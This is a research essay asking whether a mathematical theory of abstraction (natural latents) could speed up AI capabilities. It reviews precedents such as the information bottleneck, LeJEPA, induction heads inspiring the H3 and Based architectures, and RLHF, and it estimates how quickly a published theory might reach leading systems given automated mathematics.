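Tishby also used the theory to explain why ordinary deep networks work. In 2017, he and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argued that networks first fit the data and then spend a longer phase discarding information about the input, and that this compression is why they do well on new data. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021), it isn't clear that compression causes the good performance. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites work by Saxe and colleagues, who found that networks can do well on new data without compressing, and a review by Geiger,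 who concluded that compression is more likely to be absent. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) still describes the results as inconsistent. Because the explanation is so contested, it gives developers little reason to add compression to their training.

### Disentangled representations

Pictures of a chair might vary in the chair's position, its colour and the lighting. A disentangled representation stores each of these factors in its own coordinate, so that changing one factor changes one coordinate. Many researchers expected such representations to make later tasks easier to learn, and they built methods to find them without labels. Most of the methods start from the variational autoencoder and push its coordinates to be statistically independent:

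p(z₁, …, z_d) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d)

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that assuming the true factors are independent isn't enough to recover them from unlabelled data. Suppose the true factors are two independent quantities, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. Each mixes both factors, but it is impossible to tell which pair is the true one from any amount of unlabelled data. The theorem extends this to any smooth distribution with independent factors. A method can therefore succeed only if it includes a further assumption that happens to suit the data.

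Real data might suit the assumptions that existing methods make, so Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 networks, using six methods at six strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random starts for each combination. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They couldn't pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels, and they found no evidence that better disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a network can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

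The experiment used one small architecture and mostly simple pictures of objects, so disentanglement may still help elsewhere. But this is the clearest failure of the four, because the theory came first, researchers built what it described, and the expected reduction in the data needed did not appear.

### White-box transformers

Coding-rate reduction is a theory about the geometry of a representation. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, argue that a network should arrange its tokens (for images, small patches) into a few flat groups that point in different directions. They measure compactness by the number of bits needed to record each token to a precision of ε:

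R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / Nε²) Z Zᵀ)

Z holds N tokens with d coordinates each. If two-dimensional tokens have a variance of 1 in each direction and ε² is 0.02, recording one takes about 6.7 bits. Squeezing the same total variance onto a single line cuts this to about 3.8 bits. The full objective is

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Rᶜ(Z) is the number of bits needed to record the tokens within their groups, and ‖Z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries. The score is high when the tokens are spread out overall, are compact within each group and have mostly zero entries.

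Yu and colleagues optimize this objective in small steps and make each step a layer of a network. The step that reduces Rᶜ closely resembles attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. Another step, which makes the tokens sparse, replaces the ordinary layers that come after attention. They call the resulting network CRATE.

Transformers already existed, so the theory mostly arrived at a known design. It changed only details, such as using one learned projection where standard attention uses three. Yu and colleagues describe CRATE's performance on images as "very close" to ViT, the standard vision transformer. That is a good result for a network derived from a formula, but it is not an improvement in capabilities.

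*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), a longer paper with the same main title, describes CRATE's internal representations as much easier to interpret than those of ordinary transformers. It also says that CRATE uses the most basic design choices available, so a more heavily tuned version might do better. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that presents the same design, shows that each layer reduces the two quantities it was designed to reduce. This case is fairly reassuring about spillover, since the theory made networks easier to inspect without making them more accurate.

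### LeJEPA

LeJEPA is the best example of theory coming before the method. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of method that learns from unlabelled data by predicting the features of one view of an image from those of another, such as a different crop. A network can meet this objective without learning anything useful by giving every image the same features. Earlier methods prevented this collapse with various tricks, such as training the network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

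Balestriero and LeCun first asked how features should be distributed if nobody knows what tasks they will serve. They proved that, under some regularity conditions, a round Gaussian cloud (one with the same spread in every direction) minimises the worst-case error of several simple predictors. They then built a penalty, SIGReg, that pushes features towards this shape. It projects the features onto many random lines and tests whether each one-dimensional projection looks Gaussian. The whole loss is

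(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg

LeJEPA takes about 50 lines of code and doesn't need the tricks that earlier methods used. A simple classifier trained on the frozen features of a huge LeJEPA vision transformer reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. I-JEPA, an earlier method from the same family, scored 79.3% with a model of the same size.

LeJEPA looks better when network size and amount of training are taken into account. Across eight other data sets, a LeJEPA network averaged 79.5% with all the labels available, against 78.5% for an I-JEPA network with twice as many parameters and three times as many training passes. But an improved version of I-JEPA averaged 80.7%, and it also beat that LeJEPA network when only one or ten labelled examples per class were available.

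Later work has found faults in both the penalty and the theory. *VISReg* (2026) points out that SIGReg's correction weakens as the features collapse, which is when it is needed most. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), Das and Chaudhari built batches of 64-dimensional features that used only 32 dimensions, and SIGReg's test accepted 90% of the batches as properly Gaussian.

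Das and Chaudhari also question whether a Gaussian is the right target. In a round Gaussian cloud, a feature vector's length is independent of its direction. But the vectors for different crops of an ambiguous photograph tend to differ, and a network can reduce its prediction error by making those vectors shorter. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, the researchers got 78.9% accuracy with SIGReg and 80.0% with a penalty that enforced the Gaussian target more closely. Accuracy rose to 81.0% when they dropped the requirement that length and direction be independent. So the theorem led researchers to a useful objective even though the best features do not have the distribution it identifies as optimal. The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, and the tasks people care about have more structure.

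Their final method, PolarReg, needed 86 passes through ImageNet to match the accuracy that VISReg reached in 400. The results they compile show where this leaves the family:

| Method | Vision transformer | Training passes | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT | base | 400 | 79.8% |
| I-JEPA | huge | 300 | 79.3% |
| PolarReg | large | 400 | 78.8% |
| DINO | base | 400 | 78.2% |
| VISReg | large | 400 | 77.0% |
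| LeJEPA | large | 100 | 75.6% |

iBOT and DINO are older methods that rely on the tricks LeJEPA removes. iBOT still has the highest accuracy, and with a smaller network than PolarReg's.

Other researchers have taken up SIGReg quickly, at least in small systems. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used it in a 15-million-parameter model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The model plans up to 48 times faster than a rival built on a large pretrained network, mainly because it uses about 200 times fewer tokens for each video frame. SIGReg itself made training simpler, with one loss setting to tune instead of the closest alternative's six. In reinforcement learning, where networks learn from rewards, *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) reports that SIGReg gave the best overall results of the penalties tested.

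### How close are these theories to natural latents?

Of these theories, the information bottleneck selects the summary closest to a natural latent. With X₁ as the input, X₂ as the target and β close to zero, the best summary is the smallest function of X₁ that keeps everything useful for predicting X₂. If an exact natural latent exists over X₁ and X₂, it carries the same information as this summary, because each is a function of the other. The summary mediates between X₁ and X₂, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem the natural latent is a function of it. The natural latent is also a function of X₁ that mediates, so the smallest such summary must be a function of the natural latent. Developers have therefore had a practical objective with nearly the same aim since 2016, and it produced modest gains. Natural latents add the guarantee about translating between minds, which matters more for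 alignment than for accuracy.

Disentanglement is about the form of a summary, which the present theory of natural latents leaves mostly open. In Locatello and colleagues' example, the pair (z₁, z₂) and its rotated version carry the same information, so if one is a natural latent, the other is too. Applying the theory to fewer observables can sometimes resolve this ambiguity. If one group of sensors depends only on z₁, the natural latent over that group is z₁ alone, since nobody could recover a mixture of z₁ and z₂ from those sensors. When every observable depends on both factors, the ambiguity remains.

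Coding-rate reduction has the least in common with natural latents. It rewards representations with a particular geometry and doesn't measure whether a summary explains what separate parts of the world share.

LeJEPA trains the features of one view to predict those of another, which rewards redundancy and so resembles half of the definition of a natural latent. SIGReg rules out constant features by requiring a Gaussian spread, whereas the definition of a natural latent rules out constant summaries through mediation. LeJEPA's loss doesn't directly require the features to include everything the views share.

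A later theorem brings the two theories closer. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) assumes that the world has independent Gaussian hidden variables, that a second view contains slightly changed values of them, and that a network receives only some complicated function of each view. It proves that any network satisfying LeJEPA's two goals perfectly must recover the hidden variables, up to a rotation. If each variable has correlation ρ between the views, a linear feature of the variables also has correlation ρ, but a purely quadratic one has only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³, so any nonlinear distortion makes the views harder to match. For example, when ρ is 0.9, a linear feature has correlation 0.9, while one with half its variance in a quadratic part has correlation 0.855.

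This theorem constrains the form of the summary far more than the natural-latent theorems do, but it needs much stronger assumptions. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, only Gaussian variables give the guarantee. In simulations, the learned features explained more than 99.9% of the variation in up to 2,048 hidden variables. With pictures of a two-jointed robot arm, they explained 95% when the experimenters drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, but never more than 50% when the angles came from the arm performing a task. The theorem came six months after LeJEPA, so in this case the method came before the theory that most resembles natural latents.

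No result about natural latents has yet produced a competitive learning algorithm, as far as published work shows. The closest is the resampling recipe, which is still impractical for images.

### How large a spillover does the record suggest?

In these cases, the theory usually led to a method that performed about as well as the standard one and was sometimes easier to train or understand. If natural latents followed the same pattern, the first method based on them would probably save some tuning, and perhaps some training time, in small research systems. It probably wouldn't beat the most heavily engineered alternatives.

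A theory may contribute more through later methods than through the first one built from it. PolarReg, which greatly reduced the training needed, came a year after LeJEPA, from researchers who had worked out where the original theory went wrong. The record is also poor evidence about the most ambitious kind of success, a general algorithm for finding natural summaries in raw data, because none of these theories supplied one.

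Choosing the cases with hindsight also affects the answer. For example, Yu and colleagues mention Tweedie's formula, an older result in statistics. It gives the best guess at a clean signal from a noisy one:

best guess = noisy signal + σ² × ∇ log q(noisy signal)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and q is the probability density of noisy signals. The formula is now part of the theory behind diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. It isn't usually considered a theory of representation, but including it would make the record of mathematical theory look much better. On the other hand, many theories of representation have presumably led to nothing and been forgotten, and including those would make the record look worse.

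Even a random sample of four theories could easily miss rare large successes. If half of all such theories eventually produced a large gain, a sample of four would still have a 6% chance of including none of them. If a quarter did, the chance would be 32%. Companies may also use these ideas more than is apparent from published papers, because the leading ones do not release their full training methods and have good reason to keep secret any that give them an advantage.

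## Has safety research on model internals helped build stronger models?

Safety research on model internals has helped a little, mostly by giving designers better tests. Researchers developed most of the theories in the previous section to improve machine learning, so those cases can't show how often safety research contributes to stronger models. The best-documented example began at the AI company Anthropic, where researchers studying the internals of transformers for safety reasons described a mechanism called an induction head. Within a year, other researchers were using the finding to design alternatives to the transformer. The new models needed less computation to process long texts, but they were usually worse than good transformers at recalling information from earlier in a text.

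### What an induction head does

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, and they hoped this research would help people find safety problems in advance.

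A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a letter mentions "Dana Petrov" once and later mentions "Dana" again:

1. At the word "Petrov", the earlier head records that the previous word was "Dana".
2. At the second "Dana", the induction head looks for positions with that record and finds "Petrov".
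3. It copies "Petrov" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word.

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads appeared early, just as in-context learning sharply improved, and when they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning ability. For large models the evidence was only correlational, though later work has strengthened that evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion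 parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

### From a mechanism to a design

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the work. State-space models avoid the cost by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it at each token:

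xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input, xᵢ the memory and yᵢ the output. In 2022 these models did well on audio but badly on language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested models on the task that induction heads perform (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). A model reads a short sequence containing a special marker, and when the marker reappears, the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. A second test, associative recall, uses several pairs, so after reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the model should answer 2. Fu and colleagues justified both tests by citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such abilities account for most in-context learning. Attention scored 100% on both tests. Gated State Spaces, a state-space model designed for language, scored 78% on associative recall and only 6.8% on the induction test, where guessing gives 5%.

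Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state-space models could neither store the token after a particular event nor compare tokens far apart. Their new layer, H3, does both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The shift memory keeps the last few tokens. If the previous token was "a", the inner multiplication stores the current token, say 3, in the second memory, which holds it for the rest of the text. The outer multiplication retrieves it when "a" appears again. The two attention heads do nearly the same thing. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the tests.

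H3 also did better than Gated State Spaces on real text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. On a collection of web pages, Gated State Spaces had a perplexity of 24.0, H3 21.0 and a transformer 20.6. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 for the rest reached 19.6, which beat the transformer. But a hybrid of attention and Gated State Spaces reached 19.8, even though Gated State Spaces had nearly failed the induction test. The design inspired by induction heads therefore lowered perplexity by only 0.2 once a model had two attention layers.

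*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalised H3 and again used tests from interpretability research. Its model, Hyena, recalled the right item 97.2% of the time in sequences of 131,000 tokens, compared with 0.6% for H3. On the Pile, a large collection of text, a 355-million-parameter Hyena used about 18% less computation than a GPT-style transformer and reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with the transformer's 9.1.

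### The tests were too easy

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models with a more modern recipe, and Hyena and H3 no longer appeared to match transformers. At about 355 million parameters, attention had a perplexity of 9.44, Hyena 10.07 and H3 10.38. On average, 82% of the gap between attention and the other architectures came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of words from earlier in the text, though these were 6.4% of all tokens. On such tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size.

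Models that passed the recall tests were still bad at recall in real text. The tests had asked one question per sequence, always at the same position, with fewer than 50 possible tokens, while real text requires many recalls at unpredictable distances. Arora and colleagues introduced a harder test with many questions per sequence and showed that adding a little attention, at positions that depended on the input, closed 97.4% of the gap.

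They used the harder test to design Based, described in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024). Based combines exact attention over a window of about 64 tokens with linear attention, a cheaper approximation that keeps a fixed-size summary of everything earlier. The paper also proves that for any recurrent model to pass the harder test exactly, its memory must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Better design can improve recall for a given amount of memory, but it can't remove this limit.

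The table below gives results for models with about 360 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Transformer++ is a transformer with modern improvements, and Mamba is a newer state-space model. The last column is accuracy at extracting facts from documents.

| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens | Fact extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 8.39 | 1.87 | 58.0% |
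| Mamba | 8.64 | 2.21 | 6.5% |
| Based | 8.65 | 2.07 | 11.7% |
| H3 | 10.60 | 4.88 | 0.6% |

At 1.3 billion parameters, Based extracted facts correctly 24.4% of the time, compared with 12.9% for Mamba and 73.2% for the transformer. Based could generate text up to 24 times faster than an optimised transformer, but a transformer was still the better choice for anyone who mainly needed reliable recall.

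It is hard to say how much of this depended on Anthropic's finding. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back to 1969 research on memory models, and neural-network researchers were using versions of it by 2014. The discovery of induction heads gave designers a strong reason to think this old test mattered for language, and a mechanism to imitate. They might have reached similar designs without the discovery, probably somewhat later.

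### Did leading models adopt the designs?

There is no good public evidence that a leading model uses H3, Hyena or Based. The broader pattern of combining a few attention layers with many layers that need less compute has spread. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a study of such hybrids, cites Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H, Granite 4.0 and Jamba, all from established developers. It finds that the attention layers look up information, while the other layers help determine what to look for. But these hybrids are not evidence of descent from H3, because the idea was already in use with Gated State Spaces, and the hybrid results above suggest that it works with several kinds of lower-compute layer.

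The tests have stayed in use longer than the architectures. *Mamba* (2023) reports an induction test taken from Olsson and colleagues. The model learned the task on sequences of 256 tokens and still solved it on sequences of about a million. Several of the recent hybrid models contain Mamba layers, so this is probably the most direct link between induction heads and widely used models, although passing the test doesn't mean the test shaped Mamba's design.

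In 2026, *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* used the harder recall test from *Zoology* to compare newer layers, and found that those that gradually forget old information were slower to learn the task. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) pairs a recurrent memory with attention over a short window, as Based did, though Based may not have influenced the design. Lehman and Stanley's experiments from the same year used knowledge of good internal organisation to train better networks, but only for drawing simple pictures. These recent cases give designers useful information, but they do not show that a finding about internals changed how a frontier model was trained.

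### Is interpretability useful to developers at all?

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, thinks sceptics underrate its practical record. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several improvements that he credits to it:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualising what a network responds to, and found a better image classifier.
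- The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3 and Based.
- Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to steps in a simpler model, improved methods for steering language models from inside.
- The discovery of register tokens, extra tokens that a network can use as working space, improved vision transformers.

He also credits studies of attention with many basic improvements, and close study of how transformers represent word order with making very long inputs possible. The H3 and Based papers support his wording. The finding did contribute to better state-space models, though transformers remained ahead on recall.

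Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability. Developers examine their networks all the time, so by this definition interpretability has almost certainly helped build stronger models. His list is therefore better evidence that understanding networks is useful than that safety research contributes to stronger models. The 2013 work, for example, came before most safety research on neural networks. Potts also says he cannot yet point to a case where interpretability played a major part in making a model safer.

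In *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum discussion of H3, one commenter took the opposite view, arguing that none of the earlier capability gains credited to interpretability had reached state-of-the-art models or survived scaling. The commenter cited Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the argument that simple methods given more computation eventually outperform methods with human knowledge built in. Asked for exceptions other than attention, the commenter named skip connections, better encodings of word order and layer normalisation. Potts uses word order as an example to support his own view, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability.

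The same commenter did not think the record was reassuring. If successes are rare, a handful of failures is weak evidence about how likely the next success is, and a single success could matter a great deal. Interpretability may also have done little for capabilities because it isn't very good yet. Tools that let people understand large models well enough to make them safe would probably help developers much more than existing tools have.

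Another commenter contrasted broad and narrow research on model internals, a distinction that bears directly on abstraction research. Anthropic studied transformers in general, and its results attracted people who wanted better architectures. A smaller project studied how values work inside models and produced a method for steering them. The commenter concluded that broad research tends to help capabilities because its findings have more easy uses in capabilities work and more people are looking for them. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make progress may be worth little to developers who already have many, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be worth a lot. The reply seems right about the value of each finding, but two examples are too few to show whether the higher value of an alignment finding outweighs the larger number of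 capabilities uses.

### Training on human feedback

The most disputed case of safety work with commercial effects is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though it is not research on internals. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well by those predictions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) stood by his decision to work on it.

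Part of his defence was that the method mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. A critic in the discussion of the post found this baffling, since human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The critic attributed most of that effect to human feedback.

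Another participant in the same discussion doubted that the research had changed much. John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, so the team would probably have developed this method or something equally good. The $10 billion figure doesn't account for that, or for the possibility that ChatGPT's free and simple chat interface deserves part of the credit given to human feedback. Even so, the critic identified a spillover that benchmarks don't measure. A modest technical improvement can attract a lot of money if it turns a research system into a popular product.

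The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway is weaker for natural latents, because only a few researchers work on the theory, while many were already working on reinforcement learning in 2017.

### When safety scores rise with capabilities

Progress on safety can be hard to distinguish from progress on capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models on common safety benchmarks and found that the scores often correlated highly with the models' general capabilities and the computation used to train them. On a benchmark with such a correlation, a developer can make a model appear safer just by making it more capable.

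These correlations describe finished models, not the effects of any piece of research, so they don't measure spillover. A high correlation may only mean that capable models answer safety questions better. *Safetywashing* also points out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

They do suggest a difficulty for abstraction research. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, more capable models may have cleaner versions of the concepts people use. A score for how natural a model's concepts are would then rise with capabilities, even if nobody got better at reading or directing those concepts. This is an inference, but it is a reason to judge the theory by what people can do with a model's concepts as well as by how natural the concepts look.

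### What carries over to a theory of abstraction

The induction-head case began with the study of working models. Transformers already recalled words well, so when researchers found the mechanism behind this, designers knew that copying it would be useful. Anthropic researchers first found induction heads by using a mathematical framework to analyze small transformers they had already trained. Formal results on how the heads emerge during training came later. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified transformer that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

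Natural latents came from general mathematics rather than from the study of a working network, and nobody has yet shown that a particular ability of a leading model depends on them. Model designers therefore have no proven mechanism to copy, which makes spillover like that from induction heads less likely in the near term.

Model designers can reuse a test more easily than a mechanism, and the present theory might already be enough to produce a test. A researcher could generate data with a known natural latent, as in the twenty-sensor example, and measure how many examples each architecture needs to find it. Designers could then try to improve the architectures that do badly. The history of H3 suggests that the first such test would be too easy, and that good scores on it would be weak evidence of good performance on real text.

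The measuring tool that Wentworth hopes to build would make the two cases much more similar. Researchers could use it to look for natural latents in working models, disable them and see which abilities disappear, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. With a general tool, they could also find many useful mechanisms instead of one, and designers could copy each of them.

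## How quickly could a published theory reach the leading AI systems?

Before a published theory of abstraction could change a leading AI system, someone would have to turn it into a usable algorithm, show that the algorithm works in a small test, and show that it still beats the alternatives at large scale. A developer would then have to adopt it. At the pace of earlier research, these stages would take perhaps seven or eight years, based on some rough figures from Wentworth. Automated research could shorten that a lot, but probably more in the early stages than in the later ones.

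### From a theorem to an algorithm

Wentworth calls the distance between a correct theory and a working application the theory-practice gap. In *The Plan*, he expected most of the work of understanding abstraction to go into crossing this gap, but he expected only the first few crossings to be very hard. Once the first field-effect transistor worked, engineers could invent other solid-state devices without much new theory. If natural latents are similar, the first practical use might take years, but others could follow quickly.

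According to *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth had privately guessed that his programme would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for crossing the gap between theory and practice. A year in, the theory was ahead of his expectations and the practice slightly behind, which he said might mean the theory was becoming disconnected from reality. He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, but these attempts basically didn't work. A more limited calculation in a small image-generating network went quite well.

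*The Plan − 2024 Update* recounts that Wentworth and Lorell then tried to cross the gap quickly. They spent three to four months on an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside a standard image generator, for example to move one person's head. They took the easiest option at each step. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they now call the project a major mistake. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

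These attempts used an incomplete theory, so a complete one might be put to use faster. But even a clear formula can take a long time to become a practical method. Alemi and colleagues' way of training deep networks with the information bottleneck came 17 years after the bottleneck itself, while the LeJEPA training method was published together with its theorem. The delay depends largely on whether anyone knows how to calculate the quantity in the theory, and nobody knows how to do that for natural latents in realistic data.

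Another cause of delay is that hardly anyone is trying to build on the theory. In the 2023 dialogue *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Wentworth said that close to zero people had usefully built on his technical posts.

### From a small test to a large one

Small tests are quick. Wentworth writes that running an experiment and exploring its results takes him a few days, or a couple of weeks at most, much less than each round of theory takes. But the results of small tests are unreliable. H3 and Hyena seemed to nearly match transformers until Arora and colleagues trained them with a more modern recipe and tested them harder.

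In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that more computation eventually beats built-in knowledge, which is a general reason to expect such disappointments. The chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers in the field had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short run, but that progress then levels off.

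A network hand-wired around natural latents would be an obvious candidate for this fate, but an algorithm that finds abstractions in raw data would not, because Sutton wants researchers to build in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. Wentworth reads the essay this way too. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he argues that hand-coded concepts failed because researchers picked them without doing the work to find the natural ones, and that learning succeeded because networks found the natural ones.

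That fits Sutton's advice about methods, but it leaves out part of the essay. Sutton also calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about things like space and objects. A theory of abstraction is an attempt to find a simple account of such things. So the bitter lesson counts heavily against special architectures, less against a new training objective, and hardly at all against a general algorithm that keeps improving with more computation. Only a large test can show whether an algorithm does keep improving.

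A fixed saving in computation also matters less when computing power is growing quickly. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, a method that halves the computation needed equals one year's growth. The advantage lasts if the method works equally well at every scale, but disappears if larger ordinary networks learn the same structure without it.

Even a very successful design takes time to produce strong results. In the comments on the 2022 update, Wentworth recalls that the first really impressive transformer models came two to three years after the transformer was introduced.

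### Adoption by a developer

A developer has to compare any new method with a system its engineers have already tuned heavily, and a failed training run at full scale is expensive. But developers compete, so a clear improvement at large scale would give them a strong reason to switch. Adoption could be quick, and outsiders might not notice it, because the leading companies keep much of their training secret.

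Allowing five years for the theory-practice gap and two or three for scaling up gives a total of seven or eight. This is only a rough guide because the five years was a gut estimate for a whole alignment programme, the stages can overlap, and both figures date from before AI did much research.

### What automated mathematics changes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

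The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved it, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, the guide was already 265 pages long, but it reduced the theorem to 13 statements that it did not yet prove in full.

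This kind of checking would catch mistakes like the one in Wentworth's earlier proof about the form of natural summaries. A developer might not need to understand a theorem to use an algorithm that came with it. But the "grand theorem" that Wentworth hopes for has no formal statement, whereas the Riemann hypothesis already had one that experts had carefully vetted. Finding the right definitions is a large part of the work he and Lorell have left.

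Automated mathematics also fails often, even on precisely stated problems. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, but its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Most of these results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months (*Quanta Magazine*, cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

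A theorem can be a long way from making AI systems faster. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, and one of OpenAI's results is a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. For n = 10,000, the formula gives 10⁹, compared with about 10¹² steps for the schoolbook method. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, and the new method is slower at this size if its constant is more than 1,000 times larger. Earlier record-breaking methods had such large constants that nobody uses them in practice.

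AI can also help with new algorithms. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cited their result before the end of the month. OpenAI's GPT Astra 6.2 and GPT Astra 6 helped with some of the later paper's proofs and with its writing, and the paper comes with Lean files for its own results.

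If someone could state the problem of finding natural latents as precisely as the spanning-tree problem, going from theorem to algorithm might take weeks. Researchers would still need experiments to find out whether the algorithm was useful, because a proof can establish how fast a spanning-tree algorithm runs but not how well a learning algorithm works on photographs or text.

Automation therefore wouldn't shorten every stage equally. Suppose the theory-practice gap takes five years to cross and scaling up takes two. If AI made crossing the gap ten times faster but didn't speed up scaling, the total would fall from seven years to two and a half, and scaling up would account for 80% of it. AI could also shorten scaling up by choosing experiments better, but large training runs would still need chips and time.

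### What faster research does to the risk

AI agents can turn published mathematics into code sooner. Until now, obscurity has somewhat limited the risk from natural latents, since few people had the time or interest to build on them. A developer with many AI agents could have them read hundreds of neglected theories, write a training objective for each and run small tests. This is an inference, as no developer is known to have done it with natural latents. But it makes the slow uptake Wentworth described in 2023 a poor guide to how quickly developers would take up a better theory now.

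The same systems might find the theory without relying on a publication. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs establish different lower bounds on circuit size, exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) for Anthropic's and the slightly weaker exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) for OpenAI's. This suggests that the companies reached the result separately.

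Publishing a theory has less effect if developers would have found the same ideas anyway. If a developer would have found a useful objective in three years, and publication lets it do so in two and a half, publishing brings the gain forward by only six months. How much that matters depends on what people would have done with those six months.

However, VP ≠ VNP was a famous problem with an agreed statement, so both companies had an obvious reason to try it. Natural latents are neither famous nor fully formulated. Wentworth reports that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had converged on roughly the same problem by early 2022, but they were all working on alignment, and it is much easier for researchers to converge on a problem than on its answer.

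Developers are also more likely to rediscover the parts of the theory that help capabilities than the parts that alignment researchers most want. They already search for better training objectives, and several existing ones come close to rewarding natural latents. A guarantee that concepts translate between minds would improve their benchmark scores less.

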